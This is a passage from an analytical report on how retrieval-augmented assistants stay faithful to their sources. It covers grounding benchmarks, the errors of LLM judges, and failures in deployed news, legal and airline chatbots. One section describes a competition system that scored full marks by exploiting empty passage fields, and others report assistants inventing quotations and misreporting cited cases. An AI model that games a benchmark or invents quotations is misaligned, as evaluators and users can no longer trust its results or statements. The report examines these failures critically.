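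Both benchmarks measure faithfulness with a RAGAS judge and adjust the result for abstention. If *f* is the share of a reply's claims that the judge finds supported, the reply's score is

$$s = \begin{cases} f & \text{if the model answers an answerable question}\\ 1 & \text{if it abstains on an unanswerable question}\\ 0 & \text{if it abstains on an answerable question, or answers an unanswerable one}\end{cases}$$

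Partly answerable questions count as answerable. A low average can therefore mean that a model makes unsupported claims, abstains too often, or abstains too rarely.

| Writer (MTRAG-UN) | Faithfulness with the right passages | Faithfulness with retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.63 | 0.59 |
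| Qwen 30B | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Mistral Large 675B | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The table covers only open models, so it doesn't show how the main commercial ones perform. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores highest when given the right passages, but it also served as a judge, and its lead of 0.02 is too small to mean much.

The human score of 0.85 shows that the metric has considerable error, since annotators wrote these answers to be faithful and reviewers checked them. Some of the missing 0.15 probably comes from the judge's mistakes. Some may come from the instructions, which let annotators rely on earlier turns as well as the passages, so a judge that checks only the passages would mark those claims as unsupported. The human answers also contain some errors, which the winners of a competition based on this benchmark found by checking the answers with several language models.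 One answer confused the data retention periods of two IBM products.

A model that scores 0.65 is therefore not making up a third of its claims. Its gap from the human score is more useful, and is 0.20 with the right passages and 0.10 with retrieved ones.

The human score falls to 0.69 with retrieved passages even though the answers are the same. The judge compares them with the search results, which often lack the passages the annotators used. Models' scores fall less because they write their replies from the retrieved passages.

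People also rated some of the replies in the original MTRAG. For faithfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, they gave 3.8 to the human answers and 3.5 to those from both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The human answers also had the highest automatic score, at 0.86 against 0.80 and 0.78. The automatic faithfulness score barely correlated with the raters' overall preferences (0.01), but it tracked their faithfulness ratings much better, so it seems to measure roughly what it should.

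### SemEval-2026 Task 8

SemEval is an annual series of competitions in language processing. For its 2026 task on multi-turn RAG, the organisers at IBM drew the test questions from MTRAG-UN. One track supplied the right passages, and another required teams to search for them. According to IBM's *MTRAGEval* page, the ranking used the harmonic mean of three scores:

$$\text{HM} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{F}+\dfrac{1}{J}+\dfrac{1}{W}}$$

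*F* is the faithfulness score. *J* comes from LLM judges that compare the reply with the human answer, and *W* measures similarity in wording and meaning, mostly to the human answer. All three are adjusted for abstention in the same way.

A harmonic mean stays close to its lowest component, which here is nearly always *W*. On MTRAG, given the right passages, GPT-4o scored 0.69 for *F*, 0.73 for *J* and 0.46 for *W*, for a harmonic mean of 0.60. If every claim had been supported, *F* would have been 1 and the mean would have risen only to 0.66. A model's ranking therefore depends at least as much on how closely its replies resemble the annotators' answers as on how faithful they are.

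The winning system in the first track, described in *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, scored 0.783, while the best baseline, gpt-oss-120b, scored 0.639. The winning system uses GPT-4o-mini to choose between replies from seven models, and the team also published a separate score for each model.

| Model | Overall | Faithfulness | Answerable questions | Unanswerable questions | Underspecified questions |
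|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.78 | – | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.77 | – | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.73 | 0.86 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.75 | – | 0.57 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Meno-Lite-0.1 (7B) | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.32 |

On answerable questions, five very different models scored within 0.03 of each other. Qwen2.5 32B did as well on these as GLM-4.6, a model about eleven times its size, but fell behind overall because it abstained on only 24% of the unanswerable questions. The whole ensemble scored 0.785 on answerable questions, compared with 0.782 for GLM-4.6 with a different prompt. That difference could easily be due to chance.

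#### The empty-passage shortcut

While building their system, the winners noticed that all 97 unanswerable questions came with no passages. Their system returned a fixed "I don't have an answer" whenever the passage field was empty, which is enough to get full marks on those questions.

Those 97 questions are 23% of the 424 counted in the team's breakdown of its score, and they contribute about 0.23 of the 0.78. The system averaged roughly 0.71 on the other 327. The shortcut probably also raised the overall scores of GLM-4.6, Gemini and Qwen3, since the team mostly didn't run its models on questions without passages. These three models' scores aren't directly comparable with those of Claude 4.5 Haiku and the two models below it.

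The flaw arises because the reference setting supplies the passages that an annotator marked as relevant, and an unanswerable question has none. MTRAG has the same gap. In a real RAG system, a search nearly always returns something, and the hard part, as in the experiments on insufficient documents, is noticing that a passage on the right subject doesn't contain the answer. The reference setting omits this harder case, yet Qwen2.5 32B still answered three-quarters of these unanswerable questions with no passages supplied.

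#### Underspecified questions

The organisers left the 78 underspecified questions out of the official ranking. In one, the user asks when "the season" of *Grey's Anatomy* began and ended, and the passages cover five seasons. RaguTeam's system listed the dates of several seasons instead of asking which one the user meant. In another, the user asks whether "this outpatient clinic" offers mental health services to veterans in Minneapolis, and the system picked a clinic and answered for it.

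Both replies may be fully supported by their passages, so a check for support can't detect that they are uncooperative. Most models scored below 0.4 on these questions. Qwen3 235B did best, with 0.57, probably because it asks for clarification more readily. Choosing the most faithful of seven replies didn't help. The ensemble scored 0.367, slightly below GLM-4.6 with example conversations in its prompt (0.381), because GPT-4o-mini sometimes chose a confident answer over a reply that asked the user a question.

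#### When the system has to search

Scores were much lower in the full-retrieval track. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) lists the top three as 0.586, 0.580 and 0.560. Its system came 15th of 29 with 0.531, which combines 0.73 for faithfulness, 0.60 from the judges and 0.38 for similarity. The system's search component was among the best in the competition, but in 86% of its worst searches no relevant passage reached the top ten.

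In *uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8*, Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write the replies for both tracks. The model's faithfulness score was higher with passages the system had retrieved (0.66) than with the correct passages (0.60). Without the adjustment for abstention, the gap was much wider (0.80 with retrieved passages and 0.59 with the correct ones).

The team suggests that GPT-4.1 stayed closer to the retrieved passages because it had helped to rank them. The empty passages probably explain part of the wider gap. When a question comes with no passages, nothing can support the model's answer, but a search returns text that can support at least some of it.

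The team also found almost no correlation (0.08) between search quality and the faithfulness of the reply; a model can faithfully repeat an irrelevant passage.

### FACTS Grounding

Google's FACTS Grounding uses single requests instead of conversations. Each of its 1,719 prompts has a document, one request and an instruction to use only that document. The documents average 2,500 tokens and run to 32,000, far longer than the single sentences in Wizard of Wikipedia. In one example, the document is about robots that clean skyscraper windows. The user mentions visiting a sister in New York, then asks how the robots work and how they affect the people who do the job now. Other requests are for summaries or comparisons. The annotators who wrote the prompts avoided anything that needed mathematics or expert knowledge.

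LLM judges check whether each response properly addresses the request and whether the document supports every claim that needs support. If someone asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, answering only that the company faced challenges fails the first check, even though the document supports that claim. One unsupported claim fails the whole response. The score is the percentage of responses that pass both checks.

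The check that a response addresses the request stops a model from scoring well by giving vague answers. In the first version, it lowered scores by 1% to 5%. The check was lenient, because a response failed only if all three judges rejected it.

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* shows how much a model's score depends on the judge. When GPT-4o wrote the responses to the public prompts, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 87% of them fully supported, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 79% and GPT-4o itself 72%. Each judge passed between 32% and 56% of the responses that humans had labeled unsupported.

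*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the prompts and replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. These scores, published in December 2025, have a margin of error of about two or three points. The last column is from a separate test in the same suite, in which models answer factual questions from memory.

| Model | Grounding in a document | Facts from memory |
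|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet (thinking) | 61.8 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 20.4 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 33.2 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 |
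| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 |

Knowing more facts doesn't make a model keep to a document. o3 knows far more than Gemini 2.5 Flash but scores about half as high on grounding. Newer models aren't reliably better either. Gemini 3 Pro scores five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-5.1 scores almost 20 points below GPT-5. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 showed a similar reversal on OpenAI's missing-image test.

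The best score in the first version was 83.6, for an early release of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The second version used different judges, so its lower scores don't mean that models got worse.

The new judges are still not very accurate. Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, about 68 of which contained something unsupported. The precision and recall they report imply the following error rates.

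| Judge | Unsupported responses caught | Supported responses wrongly failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 (49%) | 42 of 252 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 (68%) | 69 of 252 (27%) |

A program that passed every response would have been right 79% of the time on this sample, more often than either judge, but it would be useless because it would never catch a bad response.

If these error rates held for every model, a model that made no unsupported claims would score only about 78, because the judges would wrongly fail an average of 22% of its responses. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 would be close to the best possible score. A model that made an unsupported claim in every response would still score about 42, yet o3 and o4-mini scored lower. Either many of their responses failed to address the request, or the judges are stricter with those models than they were with the sample. The ranking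 is therefore better evidence than the scores, and small gaps in it mean little. Both judges are also ranked in the benchmark, and in the first version, judges scored their own model's responses about three points higher on average.

More recent results are scarce. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter, reported in March 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the FACTS suite with an average of 67.7. That average combines grounding with tests of image understanding, memory and web search, so it doesn't show how well the model keeps to a document.

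The leaderboards run by Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, are narrower still. They test document summarisation, without a conversation or a user's question. A model can choose which parts of the document to mention and never has to indicate that the document lacks an answer. A low hallucination rate on such a test is therefore weak evidence of how the same model behaves when a customer asks about something the page doesn't cover. Vectara also publishes its own model for detecting hallucinations, so it has a commercial interest in how people measure them.

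### Do reasoning models ground worse?

Several results suggest that models trained to reason before answering are worse at keeping to a document. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came last of the nine models in the first version of FACTS Grounding, about nine points below the next one. Their successors, o3 and o4-mini, came last of 15 in the second version. In MTRAG-UN, given the right passages, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.47 and DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.63. This comparison is the most informative because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason.

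Other reasoning models do very well. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 are near the top of FACTS Grounding, and gpt-oss-120b leads MTRAG-UN. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, scores nine points above o3 but 24 below GPT-5. GPT-5's high score suggests that reasoning itself isn't the cause of o3's low one.

Length could account for some of the low scores on FACTS, where one unsupported claim fails the whole response. If each claim has an independent probability *p* of being supported, a response with *n* claims passes with probability *pⁿ*. When *p* is 98%, a response with 10 claims passes 82% of the time and one with 40 claims passes 45% of the time. A model that writes long, detailed answers would therefore score much lower than a terse one with the same rate of supported claims. None of the published scores are adjusted for length.

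Length is a weaker explanation for DeepSeek-R1, because MTRAG-UN scores the share of claims that are supported and models are told to answer in fewer than 150 words. Abstention may matter more. Rosenthal and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 among the models that often admit they have no answer, and each such reply to an unanswerable question earns full marks. Much of the gap between R1 and V3 could come from those questions, with R1 nearly as faithful on the rest.

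What a model's training rewards seems to explain the scores better than whether the model reasons. The training experiments by Nie and colleagues suggest this. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 to admit when it can't do a task, which fits the scores, but it changed many other things between o3 and GPT-5, and nobody outside the company can tell which change mattered.

FACTS Grounding and MTRAG judge only the reply that the user sees, not the intermediate reasoning. A model could therefore misread the document several times before reaching a supported answer, as the small models in those experiments often did, without lowering its score.

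### When the model finds its own sources

*HalluHard* (2026) moves furthest from the original task because the model finds and cites its own sources over a multi-turn conversation instead of receiving a fixed text. This allows two kinds of error to mix that a supplied document keeps separate.

A model may cite a source that doesn't exist, such as an invented court case, or misreport a real one, for example by linking to a museum's opening hours and giving the wrong time. Only the second is a grounding failure of the kind that FACTS and MTRAG measure. It is also harder to catch, because someone has to read the source to check whether it supports the claim, while a program can often check whether a source exists by looking it up. Giving a model a search tool should reduce invented sources, because it then has real pages to cite, but it doesn't guarantee that the model reports them correctly.

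The search test in the FACTS suite only compares the final answer with a known one, so it doesn't separate these errors. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of the questions correctly, but a correct answer counts even if no page the model found supports it.

### Why the scores can't be ranked against one another

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 on FACTS Grounding and gpt-oss-120b's 0.65 on MTRAG-UN look like marks on the same scale. They measure different things.

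| Benchmark | What the model receives | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| MTRAG-UN, faithfulness | Conversation and passages | Average share of supported claims, adjusted for abstention |
| SemEval-2026 Task 8 | Conversation, and passages either supplied or found by search | Harmonic mean of faithfulness and two comparisons, mainly with a human answer |
| FACTS Grounding | One request and a document | Share of responses that address the request and have no unsupported claim |
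| FACTS Search | One question and a search tool | Share of correct answers, whatever the source |

A reply with ten claims, nine of them supported by the source text, scores 0.9 for faithfulness on MTRAG-UN and zero on FACTS Grounding. If the passages did not contain an answer to the user's question, the reply would also score zero on MTRAG-UN, regardless of how many of its claims were supported.

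Benchmarks also differ in their judges and questions. Changing only the judge moved GPT-4o's result on FACTS by 15 points. Annotators made MTRAG-UN deliberately difficult, while the FACTS prompt writers made sure that each prompt could be answered from its document. Two models can be compared safely only when they answered the same questions from the same passages and the same judge scored them. Even then, the comparison predicts little about a document assistant whose users ask vaguer questions or whose search finds worse pages.

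## What has been observed in deployed assistants

Journalists, legal scholars and courts have examined answers from assistants that people already use. They usually saw only the answer and its citations, not the passages the model received, which benchmark builders also have. Most of these assistants search for their own sources, as in MTRAG's full-retrieval setting, and the tests mostly use single questions rather than conversations.

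### News assistants

*Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (Elliott, 2025) describes a December 2024 test in which the BBC put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC gave the assistants access to its website and asked them to use its articles where possible. Its journalists reviewed 362 answers and found significant problems in 51%. Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, and that 13% of the quotations attributed to BBC articles differed from the original or weren't in the article.

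The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, then joined the BBC in a larger test, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). It used 30 questions that audiences had asked, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", each with a request to use a particular broadcaster's sources. The free versions of the same four assistants gave 2,709 answers in May and June 2025, which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and added opinion. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

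| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

Depending on the assistant, 18% to 22% of answers had significant accuracy errors. Gemini was about as accurate as the others but far worse at showing where its information came from.

The 31% for sourcing covers answers with no source and false statements about where information came from, as well as claims that the cited source doesn't support, so it is not a rate of unfaithful replies. Gemini gave no link to a specific source in 42% of its answers. It made wrong or unverifiable sourcing claims in 54%, such as crediting CBC News with an account of the Los Angeles fires while linking only to other organisations. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini was responding to the request for a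 broadcaster's sources by mentioning the broadcaster's name. Without Gemini, the sourcing figure falls to about 18%.

Journalists could check some answers against their sources. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked what China exports, ChatGPT gave many figures that were in neither of its two sources. Gemini misrepresented its source when it told the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT that US tariffs on Canada and Mexico covered certain goods, "including fentanyl-related items". The White House page it cited described the tariffs as a punishment for failing to act against fentanyl trafficking.

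Quotations need a stricter check than paraphrases because they must also match the speaker's exact words. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity quoted a union leader as saying that members "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the BBC article, she said they couldn't afford "savage pay cuts" of that size "with no mitigation". Perplexity's version would be roughly faithful as a paraphrase, but it is false as a quotation. Two other quotations in the answer appear to be invented.

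An answer can also follow its source and still mislead. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity found nothing on the Georgian broadcaster GPB's site about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he hadn't. The faithful reply was to abstain, but the assistants rarely did so, refusing to answer only 17 of the full set of 3,113 questions.

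On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the first test to 37% of 237 answers in the second. That drop is too large to be chance, but the questions had changed, and the BBC had switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. The fall in significant accuracy problems, from 31% to 25%, could be chance. The two results for quotations can't be compared, because the first is based on the number of quotations and the second on the number of answers.

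The judges also had a stake in the result, because they were assessing how other companies' products treated their own employers' work. The broadcasters are using the findings to press for regulation, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is among the media organisations suing OpenAI. These interests could have made borderline ratings harsher, but they don't explain a quotation that isn't in the cited article. The models tested included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now several generations old. The EBU said in its 2025 press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

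### Legal research tools

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, a RAG system that searches its legal database. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested this and similar claims by legal research companies with 202 questions, which were publicly registered beforehand so that the researchers could not choose them after seeing the answers. Some were bar exam problems, some concerned disagreements between courts or recent changes in the law, and some contained false premises. The researchers, mostly at Stanford, scored every answer by hand. An independent scorer agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time on a sample of 48.

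They judged each answer's correctness first. If it was correct, they then checked whether it cited a source that supported it. They illustrate the labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

| Answer | Label | Counts as hallucination? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate | No |
| No | Incorrect | Yes |
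| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Misgrounded | Yes |
| Yes, with no citation | Ungrounded | No, but incomplete |

As with the misreported sources in HalluHard, a lawyer can catch a misgrounded answer only by reading the cited case.

Under this definition, unlike the one used for dialogue, an answer can follow from the retrieved text and still count as a hallucination. In a test question about abortion restrictions, Lexis+ AI relied on a real case that described the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the answer was wrong even if it reported the retrieved case correctly. Magesh and colleagues were in effect testing both the search and the writing.

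| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | over 17% |

GPT-4 hallucinated 43% of the time when answering without any documents, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Retrieval probably helped the products, although they also differ from plain GPT-4 in other ways.

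Excluding incomplete answers, about 21% of answers from Lexis+ AI contained hallucinations, compared with 44% for Westlaw and nearly half for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI looks as reliable as Lexis+ AI when incomplete answers are counted only because it gave so many of them. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error.

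The researchers compared the hallucinated answers with the documents each tool listed as retrieved, and looked for likely causes. An answer could have more than one cause. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw. Reasoning errors contributed to 28% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 61% of those from Westlaw. Westlaw often seemed to find a relevant case and then misreport it. One Westlaw answer stated that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage describes an announcement by the defendant, the game's maker, not a court ruling.

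#### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's tool because its owner, Thomson Reuters, had refused three requests for access. It tested only Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of practical guides. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reports that Thomson Reuters objected that this product wasn't meant for general legal research. The objection was fair. The company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, which it considered suitable for such research, but that tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

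Thomson Reuters replied to the updated results that the tool was about 90% accurate in the company's own tests, in which two lawyers graded each answer and a more senior one settled disagreements. The company suggested that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions its customers rarely ask. That may explain some of the gap, since Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions and don't present their rates as estimates for everyday use. They also count an answer as "accurate" only if it has a supporting citation. However, the company didn't include its questions or the graded answers in its reply, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

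LexisNexis told LawNext that its own analysis found a much lower hallucination rate and that the researchers had used a broader definition of hallucination. The company had promised linked citations, which let users click through to a real document. A linked citation may still not support the claim it is attached to, as when a tool cites *Miranda* for same-sex marriage. The company also said it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the tests.

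#### Later evidence

In Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a July 2025 test of legal research products, lawyers and law librarians scored answers to 200 questions from law firms without knowing which person or product had written each answer. Counting only the questions each product answered, three specialist products were 78% to 81% accurate and ChatGPT, which could search the web, was 80% accurate. The specialist products scored six points higher than ChatGPT for citing relevant and valid sources. These results suggest that a legal database now helps more with citations than with accuracy. They don't show whether the tools in the Stanford study improved, because neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's approval and lets vendors withdraw before publication, which probably favours vendors that expect to do well.

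Both companies have since replaced or extended their products. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions against applying the 2024 rates to Lexis' Protégé or to Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in 2025.

However, a court has documented errors from CoCounsel. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit examined two briefs in a drug case. The defendant's lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, then worked on the draft for six hours. Every authority in the disputed passages was real, but three quotations did not appear in the sources cited for them. One claimed that the court had ruled in an earlier case, *Washington*, that "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient". The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer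 sentence in *Washington*, but the court had upheld that sentence.

Howe conceded that the AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked them properly. The court removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal and referred the matter for possible discipline. It held that citing real cases did not excuse him. *Farris* shows that a newer tool can still produce this kind of error, but not how often, because courts write opinions only about the bad briefs they notice.

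### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while planning travel after a grandmother's death. The chatbot indicated that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Its answer included a link to the airline's bereavement policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt didn't open the link, according to the law firm Lerners, and booked a flight. Air Canada later refused a refund.

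In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled for Moffatt. It found that the airline owed its chatbot's users a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It found this to be negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, as Thompson (2024) reports in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*. The tribunal rejected what it took to be Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It also held that customers can't be expected to check one part of a website against another, according to Business Law Today.

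The known facts don't establish that the case was an AI hallucination, though people often cite it as one. The answer linked to the policy page it contradicted, but the chatbot may not have had the page's text when it answered, since software can attach a link to a phrase such as "bereavement fares" by a fixed rule. It also isn't clear that a language model wrote the answer. The exchange took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer service chatbots still returned prewritten answers, and the wording reads like one. If an employee had written it from an older policy, the airline would have been just as liable, but the case would not be evidence of how models use documents.

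Liability depended on what the chatbot told the customer and whether the airline had taken reasonable care, so the ruling didn't need to settle which component had failed.

### Telling a failed search from an unfaithful reply

Evidence from deployed assistants includes faults that a benchmark with a fixed source text leaves out, such as the use of overruled cases and 20-year-old news articles. It also shows how errors harm the people who rely on the answers. But someone outside the company usually can't tell whether the search missed the right text or the model received it and didn't follow it.

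The Stanford researchers faced this problem even though all three legal tools listed the documents they had retrieved. When asked about deadlines under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI described and cited a case about tax court deadlines. The model may have received an excerpt without the key information, or it may have had the information and ignored it. The list didn't show which excerpts the model received. Gemini's answer about tariffs is similarly ambiguous because, although the White House page is clear, Gemini may have received only a fragment of it.

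Citations don't reliably show which documents a model used. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated a point from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software added citations after the model had written its answer, and left out any case that Westlaw had flagged as bad law. If so, users couldn't see the source of the claims that most needed checking.

The company that runs an assistant could usually identify the fault if it kept four things for every reply:

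- the search query, and the documents it returned with their dates
- the exact text that the model received, including the dialogue history and instructions
- the model's reply before other software edited it or added citations
- the versions of the model and the document collection in use

Suppose Air Canada's chatbot had been a RAG system with such a log. The same wrong answer about bereavement fares could then have had any of these causes:

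| Text in the log | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| The current policy page | The model contradicted its source text |
| A general refunds page that doesn't mention bereavement | The search missed the policy, and the model made an unsupported claim instead of abstaining |
| An old policy page that allowed late applications | The reply was faithful, but the document was out of date |
| No retrieved text, only a prewritten answer | The model wasn't involved |

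The airline could confirm a diagnosis by rerunning the conversation with the current policy page inserted, several times if the model's replies vary. If the answer became correct, a better search would have prevented the error. The experiments that alter a document use the same method.

The log would also make an overall error rate easier to interpret. Joren and colleagues' label for whether a text contains enough information to answer the question could divide the replies into two groups. If *s* is the share of replies for which the text was sufficient, and *h*₁ and *h*₀ are the hallucination rates with sufficient and insufficient text, the overall rate is

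$$h = s\,h_1 + (1-s)\,h_0$$

If an assistant finds sufficient text 80% of the time, and hallucinates in 5% of those replies and 50% of the rest, its overall hallucination rate is 14%. An assistant that always finds sufficient text but misreports it in 14% of replies has the same rate. An outsider who sees only the replies would measure no difference between them, although the first needs a better search or more willingness to abstain and the second needs a more faithful model.

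Companies are unlikely to publish these logs, which contain customers' conversations and often licensed documents. They could still let independent reviewers label a random sample and publish the three rates.
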